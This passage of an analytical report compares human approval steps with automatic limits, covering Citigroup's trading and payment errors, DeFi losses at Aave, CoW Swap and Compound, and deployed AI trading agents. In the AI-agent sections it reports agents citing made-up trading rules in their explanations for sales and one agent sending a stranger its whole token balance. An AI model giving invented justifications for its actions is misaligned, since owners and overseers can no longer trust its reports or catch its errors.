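These counts also can't show how well the bank's approvers performed, because they leave out the mistakes that approvers stopped. Suppose all ten of the 2024 near misses had got past an approver. If approvers catch 14% of billion-dollar mistakes, they stopped one or two others that year, and the total without approvers would have been about 12. If they catch 95%, they stopped 190 others, and the total would have been 200. To estimate the actual rate, the bank would need a log of what its approvers rejected and why.

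### How people found the mistakes later

In all three cases someone found the error within a day. In London, the trader who made the error found it. At 9:07, 11 minutes after sending the order, the trader opened the firm's risk system to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The system showed a position of minus $800 million, which was falling quickly, when it should have shown about plus $1.1 billion.

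The trader had missed a $444 billion mistake on the order screen and a $196 billion one on the confirmation screen, then recognised the problem almost at once in the risk system. The trader's skill had not changed in those 11 minutes, but the risk system showed the order's effect on the firm's position, which the trader could compare with a clear expectation.

Similarly, with the $81 trillion credit, the first two employees were looking at an entry, while the third was looking at account balances. A later reviewer may therefore catch a mistake that two earlier ones missed, even without being more careful, by checking a record that the mistake has visibly changed.

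Citigroup could still correct its own ledger after 90 minutes, but it couldn't undo its share sales in London or simply recall the money it had sent to Revlon's lenders. After the London trader spotted the problem, cancelling the orders took several attempts and about three and a half minutes. At the average rate of selling, that delay added about $350 million of sales.

This kind of review also works best on very large errors. A $20,000 payment to the wrong supplier would barely change the bank's balances, and an approver who compared the payment with the invoice might be the only person able to notice the mistake.

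### Better screens, fewer alerts, independent checkers

A defender of approval steps could argue that Citigroup's were badly designed and that well-designed ones would have worked. This is persuasive for the Revlon payment, where the warning left out the one number that mattered, and for the backup screen, which was already filled with 15 zeros. In the experiments on AI agents and cryptocurrency wallets, people approved fewer bad requests when they had clearer information about them.

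The main evidence against relying on better screens is the London confirmation, which showed the right total in a small table just before the order went out. The second official in the $81 trillion case presumably also had a number with far too many digits on the screen. Nobody knows how many other errors a better screen would have caught.

Reducing the number of alerts can hide an error, even though 711 warnings in one box seem like too many. On the same morning, a Citigroup team was watching for signs of disorderly trading with software that filtered its alerts. The filter removed 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, and those 226 covered most of the value of the mistaken basket. The team e-mailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, got no answer, and followed up four hours later.

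Another desk, covering for colleagues on leave, received 284 alerts about orders above $25 million and passed none of them on. At the time, its staff were phoning other trading desks and reading the news to find out why the market was falling.

A filter can also remove alerts that people are legally expected to investigate. *Merrill Lynch Fined $7.5M After Its System Flagged Suspicious Transactions* (IBTimes UK, September 2026) reported that the SEC had fined the broker because a risk-score threshold kept potentially suspicious activity from its investigators.

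Grouping and ranking alerts is safer than showing fewer of them. The 711 London warnings concerned one basket, and a single line showing its total value would have been more informative to the trader than the whole list. The PRA found that in 2018 one of the firm's monitoring tools did not rank alerts by size, so staff worked through them in sequence. Totals and rankings still need working data, however, and any design that relied on the missing price feed would not have worked.

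Independent checkers would have helped in some of these cases. If a second employee had typed the $280 payments into an empty form, software could have spotted the difference between the two entries. The check might still have failed if the second form had also come with 15 zeros already filled in and the employee had left them there.

In the Revlon case, a second clerk working alone would probably have filled in only the same field, because all three people misunderstood the software in the same way. They needed someone who knew the software better, or a preview of the money that would leave the bank. In the laboratory, pairs who couldn't see each other's work did better than individuals, but they were looking for visible targets and didn't share a misunderstanding about what counted as a target.

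### If nobody had been asked

Removing only the human approvals would not have changed these three transactions, since people approved them anyway. It might have allowed more errors in other transactions, including some not known outside the bank. The incidents are much better evidence that a firm should measure what an approval catches before counting it as protection than that it should remove approvals.

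A few automatic rules would probably have stopped all three errors. London needed the basket limit that New York already had. In the Revlon case, the software could have blocked payments to lenders above the amount the borrower had provided, unless someone specifically authorised the use of the bank's own money. Ledger software should automatically reject any entry larger than the bank's total assets.

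According to Gillespie, Citigroup set up a companywide tool to vet unusually large payments and fully automated the process behind the $81 trillion error. Without published error counts for either change, there is no evidence yet of how well they work.

Automatic limits can fail in much the same way as approvals if nobody controls changes to them. The PRA reports that traders in another part of the London firm changed a limit on the size of price quotes about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021, including 31 increases. The bank's rules required a committee to approve such changes, but the traders didn't know that and made them without approval.

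In January 2021 the firm had also decided to switch off some controls in the system that sends orders to exchanges, which it considered redundant because another system had already performed the same checks. A software bug switched off others, including one that stopped duplicate orders. That May, the system produced more than a million child orders in a single share, at about 600 a second. The firm's monitoring teams saw no alerts because the control that would have raised them was off, and it was an exchange that noticed the orders.

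## Automated market makers, where no one can refuse a trade

At Citigroup, an employee could have stopped each mistaken order or payment on at least one screen. An automated market maker is a program that trades by formula, with no employee on its side to refuse an order. It runs on a blockchain, a transaction record that many computers keep jointly. Investors called liquidity providers deposit two kinds of token in the program's pool and earn a fee on each trade. Traders must still sign their own orders, but the program then carries out any order that meets its rules.

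Blockchains use formulas partly because the order books of ordinary exchanges, which list every bid and offer, are impractical there, as Routledge, Shen and Zetlin-Jones (2025) explain in *Automated Exchange Economies*. Harvey, Hasbrouck and Saleh (2026) point out in *The evolution of decentralized exchange* that trades also settle almost as soon as they execute, so no back office has a chance to correct them.

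### The constant-product rule

The exchanges Uniswap and SushiSwap made one formula standard, and *An Empirical Study of Market Inefficiencies in Uniswap and SushiSwap* (2022) sets it out. If a pool holds *x* of one token and *y* of the other, then leaving fees aside, every trade must keep their product the same:

x · y = k

A pool might hold 1,000 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) and 2 million tokens worth a dollar each. The product of the two amounts is 2 billion, and the pool's price is $2,000 per ether, the same as elsewhere.

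| Buyer pays | Pool afterwards | Buyer gets | Worth at the outside price | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $2.02 million and 990.10 ether | 9.90 ether | about $19,800 | 1% |
| $2 million | $4 million and 500 ether | 500 ether | $1 million | 50% |

In general, a buyer who pays *d* dollars into a pool that holds *D* dollars loses a share *d*/(*D* + *d*) of the payment.

The program fills the $2 million order as submitted, whereas a human dealer might phone to ask whether the customer meant it, or suggest spending $20,000 at a time. If other traders brought the pool's price back to $2,000 after each purchase, a buyer who split the order into 100 small ones would lose about $20,000 in total to price movement, instead of $1 million.

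The buyer's lost $1 million goes to another trader, a stranger who has no obligation to return it. After the order, the pool's price is $8,000 per ether, so this trader can buy 500 ether elsewhere for $1 million and sell them to the pool for $2 million. The sale returns the pool to its starting balances.

### What a slippage limit checks

Price impact is the change in price that an order itself causes, and anyone can calculate it in advance from the pool's balances. Slippage is the gap between the price a trader expected and the price received, and it also depends on which other trades execute first. Traders protect themselves with a slippage limit, the smallest number of tokens they will accept. If the pool would return fewer, the trade fails.

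With a 1% limit, the buyer who pays $20,000 will accept no fewer than 9.80 ether. The buyer who pays $2 million will accept no fewer than 495, although even the quoted 500 would mean losing half the money. According to *Don't Let MEV Slip* (2023), Uniswap's own website works this way, adding the tolerance on top of the quoted price impact. A slippage limit therefore protects against changes after the quote, but not against a bad quote.

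A loose limit also attracts "sandwich attacks". Someone who sees the $20,000 order waiting could buy about $10,100 of ether first, let the buyer's order go through at exactly 9.80 ether, and then sell their own ether for about $200 more than they paid. *High-Frequency Trading on Decentralized On-Chain Exchanges* (2020) reports that in a sample of early Uniswap trades, most people accepted about 1% slippage, the default at the time. Tightening the limit reduces what an attacker can gain but makes more good trades fail.

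### Fifty million dollars for $36,000

On 12 March 2026 a user of Aave, a lending program, exchanged $50.4 million of deposited dollar tokens for AAVE, Aave's own token. Aave's website passed the order to CoW Swap, a service where outside parties called solvers compete to find the best route through the available pools. Both organisations published accounts of the trade two days later, and The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems* (2026) compares them.

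Three solvers sent quotes. The best would have returned $5–6 million worth of AAVE, already a loss of about 90%. But CoW Swap's software rejected any route that exceeded a fixed, outdated limit on computing work. The only quote that passed offered about 329 AAVE, worth some $36,000.

The website displayed the warning "High price impact (99.9%)" and required the user to tick a box accepting a possible loss of 100%. Aave's records show that the user ticked it on a mobile device. According to Rekt's *Price Impact Kills*, the user signed for a minimum of 324.94 AAVE, about 1% below the quote, and received 327.24, so the trade met its slippage limit.

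A solver with a better route then won two auctions for the order but never submitted the trade, and stopped bidding. The remaining route ran through a SushiSwap pool that held about $73,000 in total. If half of that was AAVE, then under the constant-product rule $50.4 million would buy 99.9% of the pool's AAVE, worth about $36,500, which is almost exactly what the user got.

Most of the lost money went to parties that had no part in the mistake. According to blockchain data cited by The Block, Titan Builder, which assembles transactions into blocks, took about $34 million, and a trading bot took about $9.9 million. Aave offered to return its fee of $110,368, roughly 0.2% of the loss. CoW's own contract collected only about $400 in fees, according to a reply in the forum discussion *Governance Inconsistency* that apparently came from CoW's core team.

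Aave blamed an illiquid market, while CoW Swap described a chain of technical failures. CoW's own figures mostly support Aave, because the best rejected quote would have saved the user only $5–6 million. The user lost the other $45 million or so by trying to buy so much at once. But neither company's software had a rule for refusing such an order, and CoW acknowledged that its auction could not detect or escalate a solver's repeated failures.

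Nobody has explained why the user went ahead, and the user had not contacted either team when the accounts appeared. The warning was one correct line with a box to tick, unlike the long list that the Citigroup trader dismissed. It did not stop this user, although an unknown number of others may have turned back at the same screen.

Aave responded with "Aave Shield", which blocks swaps with a price impact above 25%. To override it, users must turn the protection off in the settings rather than just tick a box when making the swap. CoW Swap fixed its outdated cap and called a checkbox "a blunt instrument when the stakes reach $50M".

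### A price that was 2.85% too low

Two days before that swap, Aave had a different kind of error. Lending programs such as Aave hold borrowers' collateral and sell it automatically if its value falls too far, so they need an outside price feed, or oracle. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that an oracle can guarantee which source the data came from, but not that the source is right.

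The collateral in this case was wstETH, a token whose value in ether rises slowly as it earns a return. To guard against manipulated prices, Aave capped its exchange rate. The cap started from a reference rate on a reference date and allowed for some growth since then. *Post-Mortem*, published by Chaos Labs, the risk-management firm that ran the feed, describes how an update went wrong:

- The firm's software tried to set the reference rate to about 1.2282, the true rate seven days earlier.
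- The contract allowed an increase of at most 3% every three days, so the rate rose only from 1.1572 to 1.1919.
- The reference date had no such limit and moved to seven days earlier as planned.
- The program therefore treated 1.1919 as last week's rate and calculated a cap of about 1.1939, when the true rate was about 1.229.

Borrowers appeared to have 2.85% less collateral than they had. The program sold about $26 million of it from 34 accounts, and the buyers made about 499 ether, or roughly $1 million, from the bonuses and the low price. Aave recovered part of that money, and Chaos Labs said Aave's treasury would cover the rest of the borrowers' losses.

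No person reviewed the update, which took effect within one block of transactions, according to Rekt's *Aave*. LlamaRisk, another risk firm that works for Aave, notes in its *Post-Mortem* that this was the first update from a newly installed automated agent and that a simulation would have exposed the fault. LlamaRisk asked for the power to co-sign such changes, so it had an interest in finding that more oversight was needed. Its point about simulation is still convincing, because a person who saw only the new rate and date could easily have approved them, while software can instantly compare the resulting cap with the current rate.

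In a follow-up to its *Post-Mortem*, Chaos Labs accepted responsibility for the update and said it was adding that comparison. People will also intervene when a correction would take too many automatic steps. The 3% limit mattered because the reference rate had not been updated for more than a year. In both of Aave's March incidents, an automatic safeguard that no longer matched the system made the result worse.

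### When the repair has to wait

Changes to a blockchain program's rules often have to pass a vote and then wait before they take effect. The wait gives people time to spot a bad change, but it can also delay fixing one they missed.

Compound, another lending program, pays its users rewards in a token called COMP. A change to those rewards, Proposal 62, passed by 729,781 votes to none and took effect on 29 September 2021. It contained a bug that let some users claim far too much. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said that nobody had a control to switch the payments off, and that at most 280,000 COMP, worth about $80 million, was at risk (The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*).

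Any change took seven days, including a compulsory two-day lock after the vote, according to *SoK* (2022), a survey of blockchain governance. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* explains that the process was meant to stop anyone from rushing through malicious code. Compound's team removed the option to claim the tokens from its website, but users could still send claims directly to the program, according to *When is a DAO Decentralized?* (2023). During the wait, someone triggered a function that moved another $68.8 million of COMP into the exposed contract, according to Crypto News Australia's *DeFi Protocol Compound Finance Looks to Restore Confidence by Passing Repair Bug*.

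A community member proposed an emergency halt within hours, but withdrew it after the vote because it would have broken other services that relied on claiming COMP. The repair took effect on 8 October, nine days after the bug. Compound (2021) counted 163,000 wrongly claimed tokens that users had returned, 130,000 that nobody had claimed, and about 200,000 still missing, then worth about $60 million. The total is well above Leshner's worst case, mainly because more tokens arrived during the wait.

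The vote was an approval step with hundreds of thousands of votes, but it caught no errors. Voters may have lacked the skill to read the code or assumed that someone else had read it. The better remedy would have been a power to stop payments immediately, while keeping the slow process for new rules.

Such a power has to cover whatever goes wrong. In February 2026 a price feed at the lending program Moonwell valued a token called cbETH at just over $1 instead of about $2,200 (Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*). A risk firm almost completely stopped new borrowing of the token within four minutes, but forced sales of collateral continued because correcting the price required a five-day voting and waiting period (Rekt's *Moonwell*). Aave was able to correct its own price feed by hand without such a wait, but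 the same freedom to change numbers quickly had let the bad update through.

### Traders with fresher prices

A pool also loses money on trades that contain no mistake. A dealer who hears that ether has jumped can raise the quote or stop trading for a minute, but a pool's price changes only when somebody trades with it.

If the outside price rises from $2,000 to $2,200, a trader can buy 46.5 ether from the example pool for about $97,600, which raises the pool's price to $2,200. The trader can then sell the ether elsewhere for about $102,400. The profit of roughly $4,800 comes from the liquidity providers, who sold below the outside price.

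Economists call this cost loss-versus-rebalancing. For a pool with equal values of two tokens, *Partially Active Automated Market Makers* (2026) gives the rate of loss, from a 2022 theorem by Milionis and colleagues, as

loss per day = (σ² / 8) × value of the pool

where σ is the daily volatility of the price. At a volatility of 5%, the $4 million pool loses about $1,250 a day. At 10%, it loses $5,000, since doubling the volatility quadruples the loss. With Uniswap's 0.3% fee, the pool needs about $417,000 of trading a day to make up for the smaller loss and four times as much for the larger one.

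Schlegel (2025), in *Arbitrage with bounded liquidity*, warns that traders don't keep all the money the pool loses to them, because trading elsewhere also costs them money. Newer designs try to return some of the loss to depositors. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) uses the pool as its benchmark for a market maker that cannot screen its customers, and instead examines how much of the loss faster price updates could prevent.

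Having a person approve each trade would be a poor remedy. If approval took a minute and the order's price was already fixed, that price would be a minute out of date, and the trader could cancel whenever the market had moved against them. Dealers have an advantage because they can change the price or refuse the customer.

### Pools and order books in a crash

The same lack of discretion can help people who need to sell during a panic, when a human dealer might well stop buying. If ether fell from $2,000 to $1,000, the example pool would buy 414 ether, paying about $586,000 for ether worth $414,000 at the lower price.

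Depositors can withdraw their money even though the formula keeps operating. In Uniswap's third version, liquidity providers choose a price range, and their money is used for trades only while the price stays inside it. *Dynamics of Liquidity Surfaces in Uniswap v3* (2025) notes that providers often have to manage these positions actively and may withdraw them. However, Barbon and Ranaldo (2021) found that giving providers more flexibility led to sizeable improvements in market quality.

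The danger of providers withdrawing also depends on how many there are. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) studied exchanges for perpetual futures, contracts that follow a token's price and never expire. Trading in the largest tokens relied on the equivalent of about 31 equal-sized providers. Trading in the smallest relied on the equivalent of about three, so one firm's withdrawal can make a big difference there.

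*Decentralized Exchange* (Lehar and Parlour, 2025) is the largest comparison of pools with order books, using all 95.8 million Uniswap interactions in its data. It found no long-lived arbitrage opportunities, so other traders evidently bring pool prices back into line soon after they drift. This is good evidence that a market can keep accurate prices with nobody approving its trades. It is weaker evidence of how much a seller would lose by trading during a crash, because a large order can move even an accurate price a long way.

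Keeping market makers in the market may also matter less than it seems. *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. II* (Novotny, 2026) used a computer model of order-book trading and found that when market makers withdrew, there were fewer orders to trade against, but this alone did not start a crisis. Crises came when trading was no longer tied to an asset's underlying value. In the model, a crisis is a long spell of one-sided orders, not a fall in price, and the model has not been matched to a real crash.

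A formula is most useful when there is nobody else to trade with. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), blockchain exchanges for tokens moved from order books to pools, while prediction markets, where people bet on events, switched to order books once they had enough traders. Polymarket, for example, replaced its automated market maker with an order book.

### How often users get it wrong

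Costly mistakes are hard to count even though blockchains publish every trade, because the records show what a user signed but not what the user meant to do. Nobody seems to have published a reliable error rate.

In *Why Does My Transaction Fail?*, Zheng, Wan and Yang (2025) analysed more than 1.5 billion failed transactions on Solana, another blockchain. Two error messages, "price or profit not met" and "invalid status", accounted for 67%. A failure over price often means a limit worked as intended, and many of the transactions came from bots. The study therefore counts trades that software stopped, whereas the $50 million swap would have been recorded as a success.

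Some individual mistakes have been documented. *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019) describes a bot that often profited from typing errors, and quotes users who publicly begged its owner for their money back. *Understanding the Security Risks of Decentralized Exchanges by Uncovering Unfair Trades* (2024) describes a case in which someone sent tokens worth $1,609 straight to a pool without using its deposit function, then tried again properly about three days later. Researchers could better estimate how often mistakes happen by counting swaps in which the trader lost more than, say, a quarter of the payment to price impact, since few people would do that on purpose.

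Even without that count, the sums at stake suggest where a check is worthwhile. A $500 order in the example pool loses about 12 cents to price impact, less than any human check would cost. Aave's 25% threshold, if it measures the share of the payment lost, would stop orders above about $667,000 in that pool but allow a $600,000 order that loses $138,000. A 5% threshold would limit the loss to about $5,300, but would also stop many people who knowingly pay a high price for a thinly traded token.

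Limits on a website protect only the people who use it, as Compound found, and not traders who send orders directly to the pool or AI agents that do so from their own wallets. A pool's program could reject any order that moved its price too far. Traders could get around this by splitting their orders, but someone who had added an extra zero by mistake would have no reason to. A second signature is also little trouble for very large orders, and the user who spent $50.4 million could have waited an hour for one.

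## AI trading agents in use

Unlike an automated market maker, an AI trading agent acts for a customer who could approve or reject each order, but most available systems don't require this. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examines 26 AI systems for trading options, which are contracts that give the buyer the right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price up to a set date. Seventeen can trade with no mandatory human step, and only three always require one. Some of the 17 have no approval step. Others have one that is off by default, that the user can switch off, or that the agent can clear by itself.

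Twenty-two of the systems can place orders. Wang and Saxena found that 10 of these have a pre-trade limit built into separate software, which the model can't override. A limit that exists only in the model's instructions is weaker, because the model may not follow it.

These counts are based on what the systems allow, so a customer of one of the 17 may still approve every order. Wang and Saxena picked some of the systems for variety and scored all of them from public documents, so the proportions may not hold for trading agents in general.

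### Approved orders with no limit on the loss

Interactive Brokers and TradeStation require customers to approve every order that an AI system drafts, but a customer can still lose an unlimited amount on one approved order.

Suppose an agent proposes that a customer sell someone the right to buy 100 shares at $100 each, for $200. If the customer doesn't own the shares and the price rises to $300, the customer has to buy them for $30,000 and sell them for $10,000, losing $19,800 after the $200 is counted. The loss is $39,800 if the price reaches $500, and it has no upper limit because the share price can keep rising.

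In a safer version of the trade, the customer also pays $100 for the right to buy 100 shares at $105. This caps the loss at $400 but reduces the money collected at the start to $100. An approval screen that shows the money coming in makes the dangerous order look better, because that order brings in $200.

Both companies' AI products can draft any order that the customer's account permits. The approval step therefore limits how often the agent trades, but not how much a single trade can lose. Capping the number of contracts doesn't limit the loss either, because a single contract can cause a large loss. The broker would need to block any order whose maximum loss exceeds a set amount, which software can check using the order and the customer's existing holdings.

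### What brokers offer, and who pays for mistakes

Robinhood, a large US broker, began letting customers connect AI agents to a trading account on 27 May 2026. The agents could trade shares without the customer approving each transaction, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*. In its launch statement, Robinhood (2026) promised only that agents would preview orders "when appropriate".

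By October, Robinhood was advertising approval of each trade, on by default, in *Put institutional power to work*. Finder, a comparison website, described the approval feature as still rolling out after Robinhood had extended agent trading to options and cryptocurrency. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, customers can also opt out by telling an agent to trade without confirmation. Many may well do so, since about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had let some commands run without asking.

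Robinhood has added an approval step to a service that first ran without a compulsory one. A count of disputed trades before and after the change would be useful, but the company doesn't seem to have published one.

Finder also compared the terms of five companies that offer AI trading to the public.

| Product | What the customer approves | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | Each trade, unless the customer opts out | Separate account; a notification for every trade |
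| Public | Each agent, before it starts | All actions stay on Public's own platform |
| SoFi (Composer) | Trading rules, set in advance | Customers can test the rules on past prices |
| Coinbase for Agents | Limits on capital, assets and trade size | Separate sub-account |
| Coinbase Advisor | Every action | Coinbase has a legal duty to act in the customer's interest |
| Webull | No approval step listed | No separate account described |

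All five companies leave the investment risk with the customer. Robinhood states in its terms that it does not supervise, monitor or audit the outside agents that customers connect. SIPC, which protects US brokerage customers, replaces up to $500,000 of missing assets when a broker fails, but it does not cover losses from bad trades. In June the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC who is accountable when an agent makes the decision, and Finder found no public reply.

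This division of losses affects who has a reason to pay for checking, because the customer bears the cost of a missed error (*L* in the earlier formula) while the broker bears much of the cost of building a good check. Trading platforms also earn more when agents trade more often.

Robinhood's support staff can check for misread instructions after the fact by comparing what the customer asked for with what the agent did. But Robinhood's terms leave the loss with the customer, so finding a mistake may not get the money back.

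### One agent with and without approval

*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) provides the closest thing to a direct comparison of an AI trading agent with and without human approval, though it covers only one agent with one operator. The agent traded simulated money at live market prices. Ordinary software carried out its trading rules, such as selling a holding if the price fell below a set level. Each night a language model reviewed the day and proposed changes to the rules. Zhang knew of no earlier published account of a working AI trading agent run both ways.

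Software checked every proposed change and would block any that was based on an outdated version of the rules, gave the agent more authority to trade, or stopped the monitoring of a strategy. From 11 to 27 August 2026, the operator also had to approve each proposal. After that, until 2 October, proposals that passed the software checks took effect automatically.

| | With approval | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
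| Length | Two and a half weeks | Five weeks |
| Nightly proposals | 6 | 56 |
| Blocked by software | 0 | 0 |
| Rejected by the operator | 2 | Not applicable |
| Time from proposal to decision | Median 8.8 hours (11 minutes to 80.7 hours) | About 2 minutes |

In the automatic period the agent added 19 rules. The operator later removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days.

Both rejected proposals were to buy more semiconductor shares after their prices had risen. The operator believed the industry was cyclical and preferred to wait for lower prices. Software can't settle this kind of disagreement. Zhang doesn't report the account's returns, so readers can't tell whether the rejections helped.

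The agent noticed an existing fault in the rules for buying Nvidia shares and proposed a correction, which was approved. The rules gave a limit as 12, meaning 12% of the portfolio, but the system recorded 12% as 0.12, so the limit could never have taken effect.

With only two rejections out of six, the usual rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 78%. The 11 removed rules also can't be counted as 11 errors that an approval step would have stopped, because the operator might have approved some of them at first and changed their mind after a week of trading, or removed them while reorganising a strategy. Four of the 11 were copies of a single rule, which the agent added to four strategies on one night and the operator deleted on one day, so the operator made at most eight separate judgements in removing them.

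If the operator would have rejected the same rules at the start, an approval step would have kept them out of the account, where they instead stayed for about a week. It would also have delayed every useful correction, usually until the next morning and sometimes over a weekend. After the approval step was removed, the operator still reviewed the agent's rules, but only after they had taken effect. The operator could then delete a rule but couldn't undo the trades already made under it.

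The operator rejected proposals much less often when they came from the operator's own chats with the agent. These still needed approval in the automatic period, and the operator approved 53 of 57 and rejected one, while newer proposals replaced the other three. The operator had probably discussed most of these changes before seeing them on the approval screen, so the high approval rate doesn't show that the operator had stopped reading the proposals.

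The comparison has serious limits. The operator is also an author of the paper, was the only checker, and explained the two rejections from memory. The market changed between the two periods, and no real money was at risk. The comparison also does not measure approval of trades, since only 12 share orders, one of which the operator rejected, went through the approval queue in the whole study.

### Faults that no proposal contained

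Some of AllPath's most worrying faults weren't in the rules, so approving rule changes could not have caught them. At one point, all four of the agent's live strategies had the status "draft" for days, so the software wasn't monitoring them and their stop-losses were inactive. Every screen still showed the strategies as normal. The operator discovered this by checking manually, and Zhang then added a permanent "not monitored" label.

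Another screen showed the time the software sent an order as the time of the trade. The order went out on a Monday afternoon but traded on Tuesday morning, about 17 hours later.

During the automatic period, the broker's system returned success messages that contained no order number. AllPath recorded the orders as submitted, although no trades existed, and used up five rules that could each fire only once. The operator noticed the problem while reading the trading journal.

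Evidence of these faults was available to anyone who looked, as were the warning e-mails that Knight's staff didn't read. AllPath's operator did look, but had also built the system and was writing a paper about it. An ordinary customer who no longer has to approve anything might open the journal much less often.

### A $450,000 gift

On 22 February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde gave a stranger cryptocurrency worth about $450,000 on paper, when it should have sent about $300 worth. Its creator, pashpashpash, explains the mistake in detail in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*.

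The creator had given the agent a wallet containing $50,000, a Twitter account and freedom to choose its own trades. Strangers then issued a token in the agent's name and gave it 5% of the supply. The agent repeatedly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of this token and sent it to people who begged for money online.

A tool name longer than the 200-character limit then caused a software error that made the agent's session unusable. The creator started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. From these, the agent picked up the habit of giving tokens away but did not learn that it already held about 52 million of them. When someone asked for about $320, the agent bought roughly $300 of tokens, checked its balance, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase, and sent all of it.

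Other observers blamed a decimal or interface error, according to Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026). The creator, who could read the agent's records, is the better source.

The loss was smaller than the headline figure. Whale Alert valued the tokens at about $442,000 and reported that the recipient sold some of them for about $40,000. Finder cites the agent's own estimate of about $250,000. Selling 5% of a new token's supply at once would probably have pushed the price down sharply, so the agent could not have sold its tokens for the full amount.

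According to Finder, the agent's instructions included "make no mistakes". A person would very likely have refused to approve a $450,000 payment in response to a request for $320, if the screen showed the value in dollars. A $1,000 cap on each transfer, or a rule against giving away more tokens than the agent had just bought, would have stopped the payment without human approval.

### Thousands of agents trading real money

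*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger case, in which 3,505 agents traded real ether for 21 days in early 2026. Owners could set preferences, write instructions and pause their agent, but only the agent could choose a trade. Software outside the model capped each trade's size and slippage. Barton and colleagues work for DX Research Group, which built and ran the system, and most of their figures come from the group's internal logs.

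Reportedly, 99.9% of valid transactions settled successfully. This doesn't mean that the agents made few errors, because software had already removed the invalid orders from the count, and a foolish trade that settles counts as a success.

In tests before the launch, 57% of the agents' decisions to sell cited trading rules the agents had made up, such as "Hierarchy rule #2". Rewording the instructions reduced this to 3%. A later paper, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), reports a higher rate once the agents were trading real money, with fabrication in 13.3% of trades, falling to 6.1% over three weeks. The two papers may count fabrication differently, but the gap is a good reason not to treat test results as the error rate in use. An owner who approved each order would have seen an ordinary sale, and could have spotted the invented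 rule only by reading the agent's explanation.

Other errors were not visible in any single trade, so a person approving trades one by one would have had no reason to object. In one version of the tests, the designers added numbers meant as a loose guide to how often agents should hold back. The agents treated the numbers as targets, and those on the most active setting traded less often than those on the middle one (8.3% of the time compared with 10.7%).

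The agents also tended to act together. All of them used the same model and saw the same market data, and on one day 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour. If their owners had had to approve each purchase, the buying would have been slower and some owners would probably have refused. This might not have prevented a price spike, since the students in the market experiments produced bubbles when they traded by hand.

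### Owners who want more risk

Some people use their control over an agent to make it take more risk. The Los Angeles Times article *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* describes Jake Nesler, a software engineer who gave an agent $100,000 of simulated money. The agent kept choosing large, stable companies, and Nesler repeatedly overrode it to get riskier trades. After he tuned the agent this way, the account gained about 7% in 30 days, compared with about 4.5% for the S&P 500 index of large US companies, but it fell by as much as 22% at times. Nesler didn't recommend giving the agent real money.

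The story shows that an approval step won't necessarily reduce risk, because an owner who wants riskier trades will approve them. It involves only one person and simulated money, so it can't establish how common this is.

Users of DX Research Group's second system created several hundred agents, which traded perpetual futures, mostly with simulated money. Users set a risk level from 1 to 5, and each step up raised the agents' leverage (the size of a position divided by the money behind it) by about 0.4 on average. The agents did not reduce leverage when prices became more volatile. Median leverage was 5 in both the calmest and the most volatile markets.

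Of 6,400 closed positions, 205 were liquidated, meaning the exchange closed them because losses had nearly used up the money behind them. These accounted for 74% of gross losses. Agents that both followed price trends and had the highest trading frequency setting produced 128 of the liquidations but only about 11% of all positions, so roughly 18% of their positions were liquidated, compared with about 1.4% of the rest. Trend-following agents with lower frequency settings had no liquidations in 411 positions.

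Owners who choose such settings may also differ in other ways, so the settings may not be the whole cause. Even so, reviewing an agent's settings before it starts would probably prevent more large losses than approving its orders one at a time, because each order from a badly configured agent can look much like the one before.

Settings also have to be enforced. In this system, an owner's written instructions could override the frequency setting, and some agents traded far more often than it implied, so owners could not rely on it as a limit.

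Barton and colleagues also tried requiring agents to work out how far the price could move before a position was liquidated. The agents stated this distance for 45% of new positions but didn't make those positions any smaller. Of the positions with a stated distance, 5.8% ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the others, probably because agents mostly stated it when they were about to trade aggressively.

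Automatically closing every position at a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by an estimated 0.39 percentage points, mostly by preventing very large losses, but the agents would still have lost money overall. The automatic stops also failed at times. In one 48-hour period, a software fault left 24 of 35 new positions without them.

The agents made money on 41% of their trades, compared with 50% for a sample of retail traders on the same exchange. The agents' positions were also four to five times as large relative to their accounts. This comparison can't isolate the effect of removing approval, because the retail sample came from a leaderboard and people may take more risk with an agent's simulated money than with their own.

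### Tests of automatic checks

*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) reports good discipline from four agents that made 2,627 trades. Each position had a loss limit from the start, and 97.5% of gross losses fell within those limits. The figure comes from Hygentra, a company that sells trading agents, and about 82% of the trades used simulated money. It is also weak evidence of the agents' own restraint, because a separate program closed positions when they reached the limit.

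The company reported that a configuration setting switched off the automatic stops from 13 to 25 August, while staff were moving the system to new infrastructure. Bitcoin rose by more than 7% on each of two days in that period. The agents did not remove the limits themselves, and having a person approve their trades would not have restored the limits. As at Knight, it was the software change that needed a second person's approval.

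*TradeGauntlet* (2026) offers a more controlled test, though only in simulated markets. Two Claude models traded for 12 minutes at a time, making a decision every minute, while prices jumped, trends reversed or other traders withdrew. The same models traded with and without automatic checks on their orders.

Neither model triggered an alert for improper trading when its task was to buy shares, even without the checks. When the models had to offer prices to both buyers and sellers, some of their new orders would have traded against their own earlier ones. Regulators object to such trades because they can create a false impression of activity. Each of two automatic checks eliminated these cases.

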